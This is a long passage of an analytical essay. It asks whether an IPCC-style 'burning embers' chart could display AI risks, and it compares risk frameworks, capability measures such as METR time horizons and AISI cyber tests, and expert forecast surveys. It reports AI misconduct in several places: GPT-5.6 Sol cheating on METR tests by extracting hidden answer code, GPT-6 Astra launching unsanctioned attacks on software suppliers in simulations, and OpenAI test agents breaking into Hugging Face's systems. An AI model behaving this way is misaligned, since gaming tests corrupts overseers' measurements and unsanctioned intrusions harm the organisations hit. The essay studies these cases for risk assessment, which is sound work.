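These results cover models from mid-2025 or earlier, so the green for cyberattacks doesn't describe a model like Astra. But the system has advantages for policymakers. One group applied the same criteria to many models, so the colours are comparable, unlike the levels that each company defines for itself. Each colour also corresponds to an action, whereas the IPCC deliberately leaves decisions to governments.

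Green is a questionable choice for the lowest zone because readers may take it to mean safe, as the IPCC's team feared, when it may only mean that the tests didn't find anything. The red line is hard to set because "lowering barriers" has no number attached. Every useful biology textbook lowers them a little, so someone has to decide how much is too much, and a benchmark score can only inform that decision.

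Outside groups sometimes work with the developers they judge. In November 2026, Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI published *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which covers models that anyone can download and run. Three of its eight contributors work for Z.AI. Companies know their own models best, but they also have an interest in where the risk thresholds are set.

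### Pyramids, grades and clocks

*Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) compares governments' classifications of AI risk with those of companies. The European Union's AI Act sorts uses of AI by level of risk and attaches different duties to each level. The European Commission shows this as a pyramid, with banned uses at the top and minimal-risk uses at the bottom. Legislators made these judgements, and they are public in the law. But because the pyramid ranks uses, it doesn't show how risk changes as models become more capable. The American standards agency NIST doesn't rank anything in advance in its risk framework. It asks organisations to define risks in the setting where they use AI, and groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

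The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, gives AI companies letter grades in its AI Safety Index. Outside reviewers grade each company in six areas, including risk assessment, current harms and governance, based on public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. In the July 2025 edition, the best overall grade was a C+, for Anthropic, and no company got better than a D for its plans to keep highly advanced AI under control.

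The grades put pressure on companies and are easy to understand, but they measure effort and openness rather than risk. A company that publishes a better safety policy can move from C to B in the same year that its models become far more dangerous. Someone who read the index as a risk chart would conclude that the danger had fallen.

Percentage scores for company policies have the same limit. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores the policies on each criterion and gives reasons. The South Korean company NAVER got 25% for how well its framework covers known risks, because it referred to harms that "many people voice concern over" without citing research and did not divide loss of control into more specific risks. The score and reasons are useful to NAVER, but a minister can't use them to judge how dangerous NAVER's models are.

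The simplest display is the AI Safety Clock, which IMD, a business school in Switzerland, launched in September 2024. IMD modeled it on the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* has used since 1947 to warn of nuclear war. Midnight on IMD's clock stands for artificial general intelligence that nobody controls. The clock started at 29 minutes to midnight and had reached 20 minutes a year later.

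The school's researchers follow how well AI systems reason, how independently they act and how far they are connected to the physical world, but the position of the hand rests on a set of judgements, and a minute on the clock doesn't stand for a measured quantity. The hand moved nine minutes in the first year. At that rate it would reach midnight around the end of 2027, but the clock can't support that as a forecast. The clock can show that its makers are more worried than they were last year, but it doesn't distinguish a risk to elections from a risk of pandemics, and nobody could dispute a particular setting by pointing to a study.

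### An international report in prose

The nearest counterpart to an IPCC report is the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Governments asked for the series at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in the United Kingdom. More than 100 experts contributed to this edition, released on 3 February 2026, which covers research published before December 2025. The report makes no policy recommendations.

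It sorts "emerging risks", those that arise from the most capable AI systems, into malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic risks (those that come from widespread use across society). The executive summary describes eight risks in about a paragraph each.

| Risk | State of the evidence in the summary |
|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | Well documented, but little systematic data on how common or severe it is |
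| Influence and manipulation | Effective in experiments; real use documented but not widespread |
| Cyberattacks | Criminals and state-linked groups use AI; unclear whether attackers or defenders gain more |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Developers couldn't rule out that models help novices |
| Unreliable systems | Failures occur now, and current techniques can't reduce them enough for many high-stakes uses |
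| Loss of control | Current systems lack the capabilities, but are improving in relevant areas |
| Jobs | No effect on overall employment; some signs of less demand for early-career workers |
| Human autonomy | Early evidence that reliance on AI weakens critical thinking |

The summary doesn't rank these risks or give them levels or colours. Bengio and colleagues write in the chapter on risks that including a risk "does not necessarily imply a risk is likely, severe, or requires policy action". The table is more like the IPCC's confidence marks than its colours, because it shows how good the evidence is but not how bad the harm would be.

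Figures in the opening chapter explain the technology, for example with a drawing of a neural network and a diagram of the stages of development. The chapter also has four scenarios for 2030 from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a club of mostly rich countries:

- Progress stalls, and AI systems do tasks quickly that take people hours, but remain unreliable.
- Progress slows, and they become useful assistants.
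- Progress continues, and they can complete many professional tasks that take a person a month.
- Progress accelerates, and they match or surpass people in cognitive work.

Bengio and colleagues consider all four scenarios plausible. The scenarios have much the same role as the graph of temperature paths that the IPCC prints beside the embers. But they describe what AI could do, not how serious cyberattacks or job losses would be in each case, so they have no equivalent of the embers.

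There are good reasons for this caution. Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) quotes the report's view that gaps in the evidence "define the limits of what any current assessment can confidently claim". Performance in tests doesn't reliably predict harm in the world, and it is hard to tell how well safeguards will work. A colour would have hidden these gaps. But the full report is 220 pages long, according to Transformer's interview *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), and a minister who wants to know which of the eight risks deserves attention first has to work it out alone or ask someone.

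An annual report also goes out of date. The team had already published an update between editions, in October 2025, because it thought the field was moving too fast for one report a year. When the February edition assessed whether attackers or defenders gain more from AI, no developer had yet announced a Critical rating in cybersecurity.

### One model at a time

The table compares these displays with the embers.

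| Display | Measured part | Judged part | Who judges | Are the criteria public? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPCC embers | Global temperature | Risk level at each temperature | Authors of the report | Yes, though "severe" has no number |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's levels | One model's test results | Whether the results amount to a level | Mostly the developer | Definitions yes, the weighing of results only partly |
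| Shanghai zones | One model's test results | Where the lines go | The laboratory and Concordia AI | Yes, though some red lines have no number |
| AI Safety Index | Some indicators of company practice | Grades | Reviewers chosen by the institute | Yes |
| AI Safety Clock | Trends in AI | Position of the hand | Staff of a business school | In outline |
| Delphi survey | None | Probability of each level of harm | 272 experts | Yes, with the data |
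| International AI Safety Report | Published evidence | What to include and how firmly to state it | Independent writing team | No levels to define |

Developers assign a risk level to one model at a time, usually when they release it. An ember in the IPCC diagram covers a range of warming, most of which hasn't happened, so a reader can see at once how serious the risk is now and how it would change with another degree.

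Developers describe some risk levels that no model has reached. OpenAI published a definition of Critical almost three years before it first used the rating, which gave governments some warning of what to look for. But OpenAI didn't tie the definition to any scale. In August 2026 a minister could read that earlier models were High and that Critical was the next level up, but had no way to tell whether it was one month or five years away. The scale on a burning-embers diagram has no dates either, but warming moves slowly along it and anyone can read the current value. OpenAI recently proposed a measure for tracking progress, based on how well its models predict text before they are trained further, but it has not attached risk levels to it.

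Tests by outsiders can show whether a developer's risk levels match what its models can do. The UK's AI Security Institute spent five months building a simulated company network called Zero Energy, in which an AI model has to obtain an encrypted administrator password. UNIAN's *GPT-6.2 Astra від OpenAI розв'язала найскладнішу кіберзадачу за п'ять годин і $50*, a Ukrainian report based on an article in *The Guardian*, gives the results. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, taking 15 hours and about $168 on average. GPT-6 Astra also succeeded every time but was much slower, and earlier OpenAI models never succeeded. The change from failure to success coincides with OpenAI's move from a High to a Critical rating, which is some evidence that the company put the level in a sensible place.

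The institute tested the model with its protections against cyberattacks switched off, on a network smaller and simpler than a real one and with no security team watching, so the result doesn't show the risk that the public version poses to an actual company. The result also surprised the institute, which had expected the network to hold out for at least several months. The burning embers rely on scientists judging in advance what will happen at temperatures the world hasn't reached. Similar judgments about AI may be hard to make, since even the people who built this network misjudged the next few months.

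## What would an AI version need on its scale, in its columns and in its colours?

Most impacts of climate change follow from warming, which kills coral, dries soil and melts ice, so a single temperature scale can serve five very different embers. Weather stations, ships and satellites measure temperature independently, and a degree means the same in 2026 as it did in 1900. AI has no such single driver. Researchers have proposed several measures of AI progress. To replace temperature on the scale, one of them would have to be measurable by outsiders and keep its meaning for years, and harm would have to rise with it.

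### Task length

The best-known measure is the time horizon, from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need. METR gives the model a large set of mostly software tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

Chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + (t ÷ h)^k)

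Here t is the time a person needs, h is the model's time horizon at 50% success, and k sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. If k is 1, a model with a time horizon of one hour has a 33% chance on a two-hour task and an 80% chance on a 15-minute one. Its horizon is therefore 60 minutes at 50% success but 15 minutes at 80%, and anyone drawing a chart would have to choose between them.

The method works well as long as the model fails some of the tasks, because the failures show where its ability ends. By 2026 the best models were failing very few. In January METR (2026) estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 320 minutes, with a confidence interval of 170 to 729 minutes. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, the estimate was 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours (Lee 2026, *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*). In May METR called measurements above 16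 hours unreliable on its task suite. Only five of the suite's 228 tasks are that long, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*.

A model can also distort its own measurement by cheating on the test, a problem that temperature measurement doesn't have. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run on the same setup. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Its time horizon is 11.3 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how METR treats such attempts. The larger figure is about 24 times the smaller, or 4.6 doublings, which is a year and a half of progress at the recent rate of one doubling every four months.

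The readings also change when METR revises its tasks. When it went from 170 tasks to 228 in January, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 138 to 214 minutes, and the horizon of one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes, although the models were the same. METR thinks the new suite is better but accepts that it measures a slightly different quantity. In March METR (2026) reported correcting a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%. Climate scientists also revise old temperatures, but they have kept the readings and can recalculate the whole series. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models in January, partly because some of the others were no longer available to the public.

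A November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which should raise the ceiling. But Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure.

The link to harm is even weaker, because most of the tasks are tidy and easy to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that, for the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of them useful. Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* compares horizons estimated from benchmarks (standard tests) with data on real research work at two developers. At 80% success, models manage tasks of about nine minutes at Google and, after his adjustments, 16 minutes at OpenAI. He calculates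 that the benchmark-based estimates are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is more optimistic about the same kind of work. Its agents' estimated success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% to 46% between March and October. The two accounts are compatible, since one describes what models do reliably and the other what they do about half the time. But both are about research, and neither shows how many people a more capable model would hurt.

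### An index, a quantity of computing and tests of one skill

The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research institute Epoch AI, covers more ground. It combines dozens of benchmarks into one score for each model, much as an IQ test combines puzzles. Gregory Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, explains the formula:

Score on a benchmark = σ(α × (C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a share between 0 and 1. If α is 1, a model that scores 88% is two units above the benchmark's difficulty and one that scores 27% is one unit below it, so the two models are three units apart. Epoch finds the values of C, D and α that best fit a large table of scores.

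Lewis objects that the size of the steps depends on the curve Epoch chose, and that other curves fit the scores about as well but would space the models differently. Test makers also aim new benchmarks at whatever current models can almost do, so a change in the tests can look like a change in the models. He concludes that no measure of AI capability has equal steps the way degrees Celsius do. He points out that if the time horizon had them, the advance from Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.6 would be larger than all the progress before it.

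This is a serious objection to claims about how fast AI is improving, but it matters less for a chart whose colours are set by judgement. To place a transition at 155 on the index, a panel needs to know that a model at 160 is more capable than one at 150, but not whether the step from 150 to 160 equals the step from 140 to 150. The width of a band would mean little, though, and the scale would still have to stay fixed. A change of units is harmless because anyone can convert between the old scores and the new ones. Epoch, for example, first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and now scores it at 150. A change in the mix of benchmarks is worse, because it can raise the score of a model that happens to be good at whatever the new tests cover.

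Training compute, the number of calculations used to build a model, has the opposite strengths. A calculation in 2026 is the same as one in 2016, and a developer knows the total before the model exists. The European Union's AI Act sets a legal threshold at 10^25 calculations. But developers seldom publish their totals, and each year they need less compute to reach a given level of ability.

Training compute also doesn't capture what happens after the main training run. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on simulated company networks, which it calls cyber ranges. In AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, performance keeps improving as the testers let a model process more text, up to the largest budget they tried. A later version of Claude Mythos Preview also completed both networks, which the version AISI tested earlier had not done. Training compute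 is therefore more like carbon dioxide emissions than temperature, because it is an early cause with many steps between it and the harm.

Tests of a single dangerous skill come closest to measuring harm. AISI has a suite of hacking exercises and estimates how long each would take a human expert. From a model's successes, it calculates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes 80% of the time. It allows every model the same 2.5 million tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per task, so that results stay comparable over the years. Results under this cap understate what models can do, but without it the best models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a horizon.

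The security firm Irregular has tests that leave more room to measure improvement. According to its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, that model solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and devices, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and neither solved any in the hardest group. But Irregular groups the challenges by predicted difficulty, and GPT-6 Astra solved 39% of the "Hard" ones and only 30% of the "Medium" ones. Someone would have to put the groups in the right order before a panel could use them as steps on a scale.

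| Measure | Can outsiders read it? | Does a reading keep its meaning? | Does harm rise with it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's time horizon | Yes, up to about 16 hours | Only until the tasks change | Loosely, where harm takes long software work |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Yes, for released models | Partly, because the mix of tests changes | Loosely, for most risks |
| Training compute | Seldom | Yes | Weakly |
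| AISI's cyber horizon | Through AISI, until models solve the longest tasks | Yes, while the suite and the token limit stay fixed | Fairly closely, for cyberattacks only |

The first two measures cover only released models, which is an important limit. METR doesn't measure every model, and its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* says that some releases may go unmeasured because the organisation is small. Developers may also use their most capable systems only internally. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic showed the evaluators a good deal of internal evidence, then redacted most of what they had found most informative. A chart maker could therefore draw the line for "today" in the wrong place.

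None of the four passes all three tests. The best available answer is probably a separate scale for each kind of risk. The IPCC's 2019 ocean report set a precedent by measuring coastal risks against sea-level rise instead of temperature. But with separate scales, the chart would lose its most useful feature. A reader of the climate embers can look across all five at 2 °C, which wouldn't be possible on an AI chart with six different scales.

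### Columns sorted by cause

The *International AI Safety Report* sorts the risks of the most capable systems into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Three columns would be too few, because each class mixes risks that need different colours. Malicious use, for example, covers both online fraud, which is common, and biological weapons, where the worry is a single catastrophe. The six columns below split the classes where the harm or its driver differs.

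| Column | Class | What the scale might measure |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Malicious use | Length of hacking task a model completes |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Malicious use | How much better novices do at relevant work with AI than without |
| Fraud and manipulation | Malicious use | How far AI messages shift people's beliefs or spending in experiments |
| Unreliable systems | Malfunction | Error rate on a fixed set of high-stakes tasks |
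| Loss of control | Malfunction | How often, and for how long, a model acts outside its instructions in tests |
| Jobs and human autonomy | Systemic | Share of working hours or decisions that people hand to AI |

The scale for jobs measures how much AI is used, because even a very capable model displaces nobody if no employer adopts it. The ember for unreliable systems might get paler towards the top, which no climate ember does, because a more capable model makes fewer mistakes per task. It might not get paler if people respond by trusting the model with more important work.

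These columns sort harms by cause, whereas the IPCC's reasons for concern mostly sort them by kind, such as who bears them, how large they are in total and whether they are abrupt. An AI chart sorted by kind might have a column for unequal impacts and another for large one-off events. Ministers could see from it who gets hurt, but the risk in each column would be harder to measure, since a single column would combine harms with several unrelated causes. Sorting by cause also creates overlaps. For example, an AI agent that breaks into a company's network on its own initiative belongs under both cyberattacks and loss of control. This overlap is tolerable, as it is for coral reefs in the IPCC's embers, because nobody should add the columns together.

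### Colours

The IPCC's four definitions carry over with few changes of wording.

| Colour | Adapted definition | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| White | No harm that researchers can detect and trace to AI | Victims and attackers often keep quiet |
| Yellow | Harm they can detect and trace to AI with at least medium confidence | Someone might have done the same harm without AI |
| Red | Severe and widespread harm | Someone has to choose a number |
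| Purple | A very high risk of severe harm that people can't reverse or adapt to | Depends on defences that don't exist yet |

Tracing harm to a cause means comparing the world with one where the cause is absent. Climate scientists often express the result as a fraction:

Share of the risk due to warming = 1 − (chance of the event without warming ÷ chance with warming)

If a hospital's yearly chance of a crippling cyberattack were 2% without AI and 3% with it, AI would account for a third of the risk. Climate scientists get their equivalent of the 2% by running models of a world that never warmed, but nobody has a model of the internet without AI. Comparing the number of attacks in different years isn't enough, because it also changes with the price of cryptocurrency, police work and how many victims report. Controlled trials, in which some people attempt a task with AI and others without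 it, supply part of the answer for a single step of an attack.

The definition of yellow works badly for a harm that might happen only once. A chart that stayed white until AI had contributed to a biological attack wouldn't help prevent one. The IPCC coloured the ember for large one-off events before any ice sheet had collapsed. A panel could similarly start yellow for biology when trials show that novices get substantially further with AI on the dangerous steps. It would have to state plainly that yellow in that column marks a warning sign, so the colour would no longer have quite the same definition in every column.

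### One column, as an illustration

The ember for cyberattacks below is only a drawing exercise. Assessing the risk would need a panel, a literature review and several rounds of judgement.

The scale is AISI's cyber horizon at 80% success with the 2.5-million-token limit. AISI estimates this horizon at 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the horizon of the best models had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. If Sonnet 4.5 was on that trend, the horizon was about 8 minutes in April 2025 and about 32 minutes in February 2026.

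Red needs a numerical threshold. In this illustration, it begins when AI adds at least $10 billion a year to the damage from cyberattacks or cuts off essential services for more than 1 million people. The White House estimated that NotPetya, a single attack in 2017, caused about $10 billion in damage, so people had already caused that much damage without today's AI.

| Date | Public evidence | Approximate reading |
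|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Models begin to complete AISI's expert-level exercises | 8 minutes |
| September 2025 | A state-linked group uses AI for most of the work in real intrusions | 16 minutes |
| February 2026 | The *International AI Safety Report* treats use by criminals and state-linked groups as established | 32 minutes |
| Spring 2026 | Two models solve nearly all of AISI's longest tasks | At the limit of the suite |
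| July 2026 | AI agents break into a real company's systems during a test | Beyond the suite |

The evidence for the first row comes from AISI, which found that no model could complete an expert-level exercise before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded on 73% of its attempts. These results show skill in an exercise rather than harm, so they mark only where yellow could start.

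The September case is the best candidate for the middle of the transition. Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a small number of them. The company estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the work. The harm is therefore at least partly traceable to AI, though the main source is the company that sold the tool, and skilled hackers might have managed some of the intrusions without it.

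With those points, the white-to-yellow transition runs from 8 to 32 minutes, with a best estimate of 16 and medium confidence. The July 2026 case, which OpenAI calls the Hugging Face incident, supports the view that this transition is over. Agents that OpenAI was testing on cyber tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. No outside attacker directed them, so there is little doubt about the cause. The incident is weaker evidence about the transition to red, because the damage was far below the threshold for that colour.

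The transition to red can't be placed with any confidence. AISI's longest task would take an expert 12 hours, and only six tasks take eight hours or more. Claude Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. The suite therefore can't be used to tell whether the next model is slightly better or ten times better, and red might begin in that range. The dashed line for the present day would sit at or above the top of the printed bar.

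The tests also don't show what happens when defenders respond. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders or defensive tools, and a model isn't penalised for setting off an alert. GPT-6 Astra found previously unknown flaws in a widely used database system and a browser, and Irregular concluded that it could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it didn't succeed against fully hardened targets. Most hospitals and town councils have networks that fall somewhere between undefended and fully hardened.

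Suppose one expert believes results on undefended networks carry over almost directly to defended ones, and starts red at 2 hours. Another thinks ordinary defences make an attack 20 times as hard, and starts red at 40 hours. These thresholds are 4.3 doublings apart, or about 20 months of progress at AISI's February rate. More tests that include defenders would narrow the gap, and AISI is building some.

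The IPCC's diagram changes colour smoothly even where its panel gave no best estimate. An ember for cyber risk would need grey hatching above about two hours on its scale, to show that no best estimate exists.

### The same column with strong safeguards

"Weak safeguards" here means roughly present practice, in which models refuse some requests, attackers find ways round the refusals, and organisations are slow to fix known flaws. "Strong safeguards" means that only vetted users can reach the most capable models and nobody steals or publishes those models.

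Under strong safeguards, attackers would have to rely on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In AISI's internal evaluations of 2025, these lagged the best models on cyber tasks by 6 to 10 months. If the horizon doubles every 4.7 months, the best models' horizon is 2.4 to 4.4 times as long as the attackers'. A harm that appears when attackers have a model with a 16-minute horizon would appear when the best models reach roughly 40 to 70 minutes. The drawing below uses a round factor of three.

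| Horizon of the best models | Weak safeguards | Strong safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| 4 minutes | White | White |
| 8 minutes | Yellow begins | White |
| 16 minutes | Even mix of white and yellow | White |
| 24 minutes | Mostly yellow | Yellow begins |
| 48 minutes | Yellow | Even mix of white and yellow |
| 96 minutes | Yellow | Yellow |
| 2 to 6 hours | Hatched: red may begin | Yellow |
| 6 to 12 hours | Hatched | Hatched: red may begin |
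| Over 12 hours | Off the scale | Off the scale |

The lag assumed here may be too long. In July 2026 AISI reported that the gap had narrowed since 2025, and a lag of four months would multiply the readings by only 1.8. But AISI cautions that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match the more recent jumps. The factor also leaves out the help defenders get from using the best models first, which could move the colours further up.

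The ember's appearance depends on how the scale is spaced, a choice that has nothing to do with evidence. If the bar shows task lengths from zero to 12 hours with every hour the same height, the whole change from white to yellow under weak safeguards takes up about 3% of it, and a minister sees a sudden jump. If each doubling gets the same height, starting from 4 minutes, the same change takes up more than a quarter. Temperature has a conventional spacing that few people would dispute, but task length doesn't, and Lewis's objection applies here in full.

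### Where the column breaks

Two models at the same point on the scale can carry different risks. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.5 and Claude Mythos Preview scored the same, within the margin of error, on one set of AISI's advanced tasks. But on the harder of the two tests of a full network attack, the later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts, while AISI reports no success for GPT-5.5.

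Models also differ in what they do unasked. In simulations run by AISI, GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks on software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models did. A scale of ability wouldn't show that difference. The IPCC's closest way of showing it is the pair of embers for the same risk under weak and strong adaptation, used above for safeguards. That pair can show who has access to a model, but showing a model's tendency to act on its own would require another pair in each column, increasing the number of embers from twelve to twenty-four.

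Adaptation embers also rely on defences mostly lasting once built. A sea wall fails in one place, but if someone steals a restricted model or publishes its weights, access controls on that model fail everywhere, and the world moves from the strong ember to the weak one within days. A note beside the strong ember could warn of this, but readers couldn't tell from it how likely the move is. Defenders also use the same models to find and fix flaws, so part of the defence improves as the scale rises, whereas warming itself doesn't make people better able to adapt. The two embers are worth keeping for AI, but the chart would need to give a date and list the safeguards assumed.

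The world warms by only a fraction of a degree in the seven years between IPCC assessments, but AI capabilities can change much faster. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that AI models can complete was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, and the next two models it reported on beat both trends. If the February rate lasted seven years, that length would double about 18 times and grow roughly 250,000-fold. That isn't a credible forecast, but it shows why an AI panel couldn't wait seven years between assessments.

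The IPCC shows timing in the temperature paths beside the embers, and this would work for AI too, up to a point. When a new model appears, the publisher would only need to move the present-day line, not the colours. That works only if a panel has already judged the colours at levels no model had reached. For warming, the IPCC could draw on decades of projections and evidence from past climates. Its special reports, published between full assessments, each took years, so an AI panel would need a much faster procedure, perhaps a standing group that reviews one column at a time.

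Measuring cost may be a better remedy for a scale that models have exhausted, since the IPCC has shown that a chart with judged colours can use whatever scale suits the risk. METR has proposed an "expenditure horizon", the budget in dollars below which an AI gets more improvement for the money than people do. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports estimates between $0 and $3,300 for six models on one task, speeding up the training of a small language model. For cyberattacks, the equivalent could be the cost of breaking into a standard network. That cost can keep falling after every model's success rate has reached 100%, for example from the $168 that GPT-6.2 Astra needed on average for the Zero Energy network to $50 or $5. Criminals also choose targets partly by what an attack costs. The panel would still have to judge what a $5 break-in on a test network means for a hospital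 where someone is monitoring the alarms.

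## Do AI experts agree enough to set the colours?

Experts can disagree about when AI will reach a given capability, or about how much harm will follow. Only disagreement about harm affects an ember's colours. Two panellists who expect the same damage from a model that can do a 10-hour hacking task will give that capability the same colour, even if one expects such a model next year and the other in 2040. They disagree only about when the line marking the present day will reach that point on the chart.

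Most surveys of AI experts collect predictions about dates. In the few that collect estimates of harm at a given level of AI capability, the median estimates of different groups are similar, but individual estimates within a group can differ by a factor of a hundred or more.

### Dates

The Forecasting Research Institute runs a standing panel of AI scientists, economists, policy researchers and people from industry. It compares their forecasts with those of superforecasters, people who have done unusually well in forecasting tournaments. In April and May 2026 it asked both groups when most panellists would agree that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. It defined AGI as an affordable system that beats a professional in the top 10% of every mainly non-physical occupation. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that both groups gave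 an 80% chance that this would happen before 2100. If it does, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047.

The three-year gap is small compared with the experts' own uncertainty. Their median forecast gives a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065, 26 years later.

The groups also nearly agreed about how much AI will change society by 2040, on a scale where electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9. Experts gave an average probability of 35% to level 8, 24% to level 9 and 11% to level 10, and superforecasters gave 34%, 23% and 8.5%. But the scale doesn't measure harm, since electricity changed society greatly without being a disaster. The groups disagreed more about whether AI's effect on the United States over 20 years would be positive, with 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters saying it would.

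The AGI question asks panellists to predict what most of them will agree on, so a sceptic who expects colleagues to be easily impressed could honestly give an early date. The institute had to revise its write-up of an early result in *Introducing LEAP* because readers could mistake 23% for the probability of an event, when it was a forecast of how panellists would answer. An ember panel should ask people for their own judgement, because otherwise it will measure their guesses about each other.

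The wording of a question can also shift experts' forecasts by decades. In 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a 50% chance that machines will outperform people at every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that all occupations will be fully automatable only by 2116. If machines did every task better, every occupation should be automatable soon afterwards, so much of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the questions were worded.

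In the same survey, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists still gave at least a 5% chance of extremely bad ones. About a third of all respondents therefore held both views, which a chart that sorted people into optimists and pessimists would hide.

The best-known disagreement comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the institute ran from June to October 2022. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes the procedure. About 170 people, half of them superforecasters and half specialists, answered 59 forecasting questions. They forecast alone, revised their forecasts after discussing them with others of their own type, and could revise again after seeing the forecasts and arguments of other groups. At the end, the median AI expert gave a 12% chance that AI would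 kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100, and the median superforecaster gave about 2%.

That question combines when very capable AI will arrive with whether it will cause harm. A low answer could come from someone who doubts that such AI will exist by 2100, or from someone who expects it and thinks people will control it. Williams's *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?* reports that superforecasters and biology experts gave similar estimates for catastrophe from natural diseases, at 1% and 0.85%. Both groups could consult a long record of natural epidemics, whereas no such record exists for AI catastrophes.

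### Harm at a set capability

Williams, Righetti and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, came closest to collecting the judgements an ember needs. They asked 46 experts in biosecurity and biology, and 22 superforecasters, for the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000. The median expert gave 0.3%. The researchers then asked how the answer would change if AI had reached each of 13 capabilities.

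The experts' median forecast rose to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on a test about troubleshooting experiments, and to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% if developers also stopped users from getting round a model's refusals and the law required companies that make genetic material to screen customers and orders. Superforecasters gave similar answers. These forecasts almost form a burning-embers column with weak and strong safeguards, but making a live virus got a slightly lower number than passing a written test, even though it is the more dangerous skill. The difference may be noise, or the experts may have treated each capability as a general sign of fast progress.

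The main chart in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* has a black line on each bar showing the 95% confidence interval of the median expert forecast. The line gets shorter as more people answer, even if a quarter of them give a figure a hundred times higher than the median, so it doesn't measure how much the experts disagree.

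In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?*, Parry, Williams and colleagues also reported the spread of forecasts. They asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists for the probability of a slightly broader event, a human-caused outbreak in 2028 with at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. The median was again 0.3%. The middle half of the answers ran from 0.005% to 1%, a 200-fold range.

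The respondents also said how the risk would change with the results of a laboratory trial, in which novices try three tasks needed to rebuild a virus. The median risk was 0.3% if 5% of the novices with AI succeeded, 0.7% if 25% did and 1.3% if 50% did. Suppose a panel decided that red starts at a risk of 1% a year. Drawing a straight line between the last two points gives:

Success rate where red starts = 25% + 25% × (1.0 − 0.7) ÷ (1.3 − 0.7) = 37.5%

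That transition is usable, but it comes from the median alone. A quarter of the respondents started at 1% or more, so they would already colour the ember red. Someone who started at 0.005%, and whose estimate rose in the same proportion as the median, would reach only about 0.02% when half the novices succeeded, and would never colour it red.

How much this disagreement matters depends on where the thresholds are set. If red started at 5% a year, at least three-quarters of the respondents would have put the current risk below it, despite the 200-fold range. Experts who give different numbers can still agree on a colour if no colour boundary falls within the range of their answers.

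Three months later, 65 of the 77 answered again, after seeing the trial's result and each other's forecasts. AI had helped the novices less than most people expected. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and 9 raised it. The median fell to 0.2% and the range became much narrower. Because they saw the result and the forecasts together, we can't tell how much of the narrowing came from learning and how much from conformity.

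For cyberattacks, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, split the harm into parts:

Yearly damage = attackers × attempts per attacker × chance of success × damage per success

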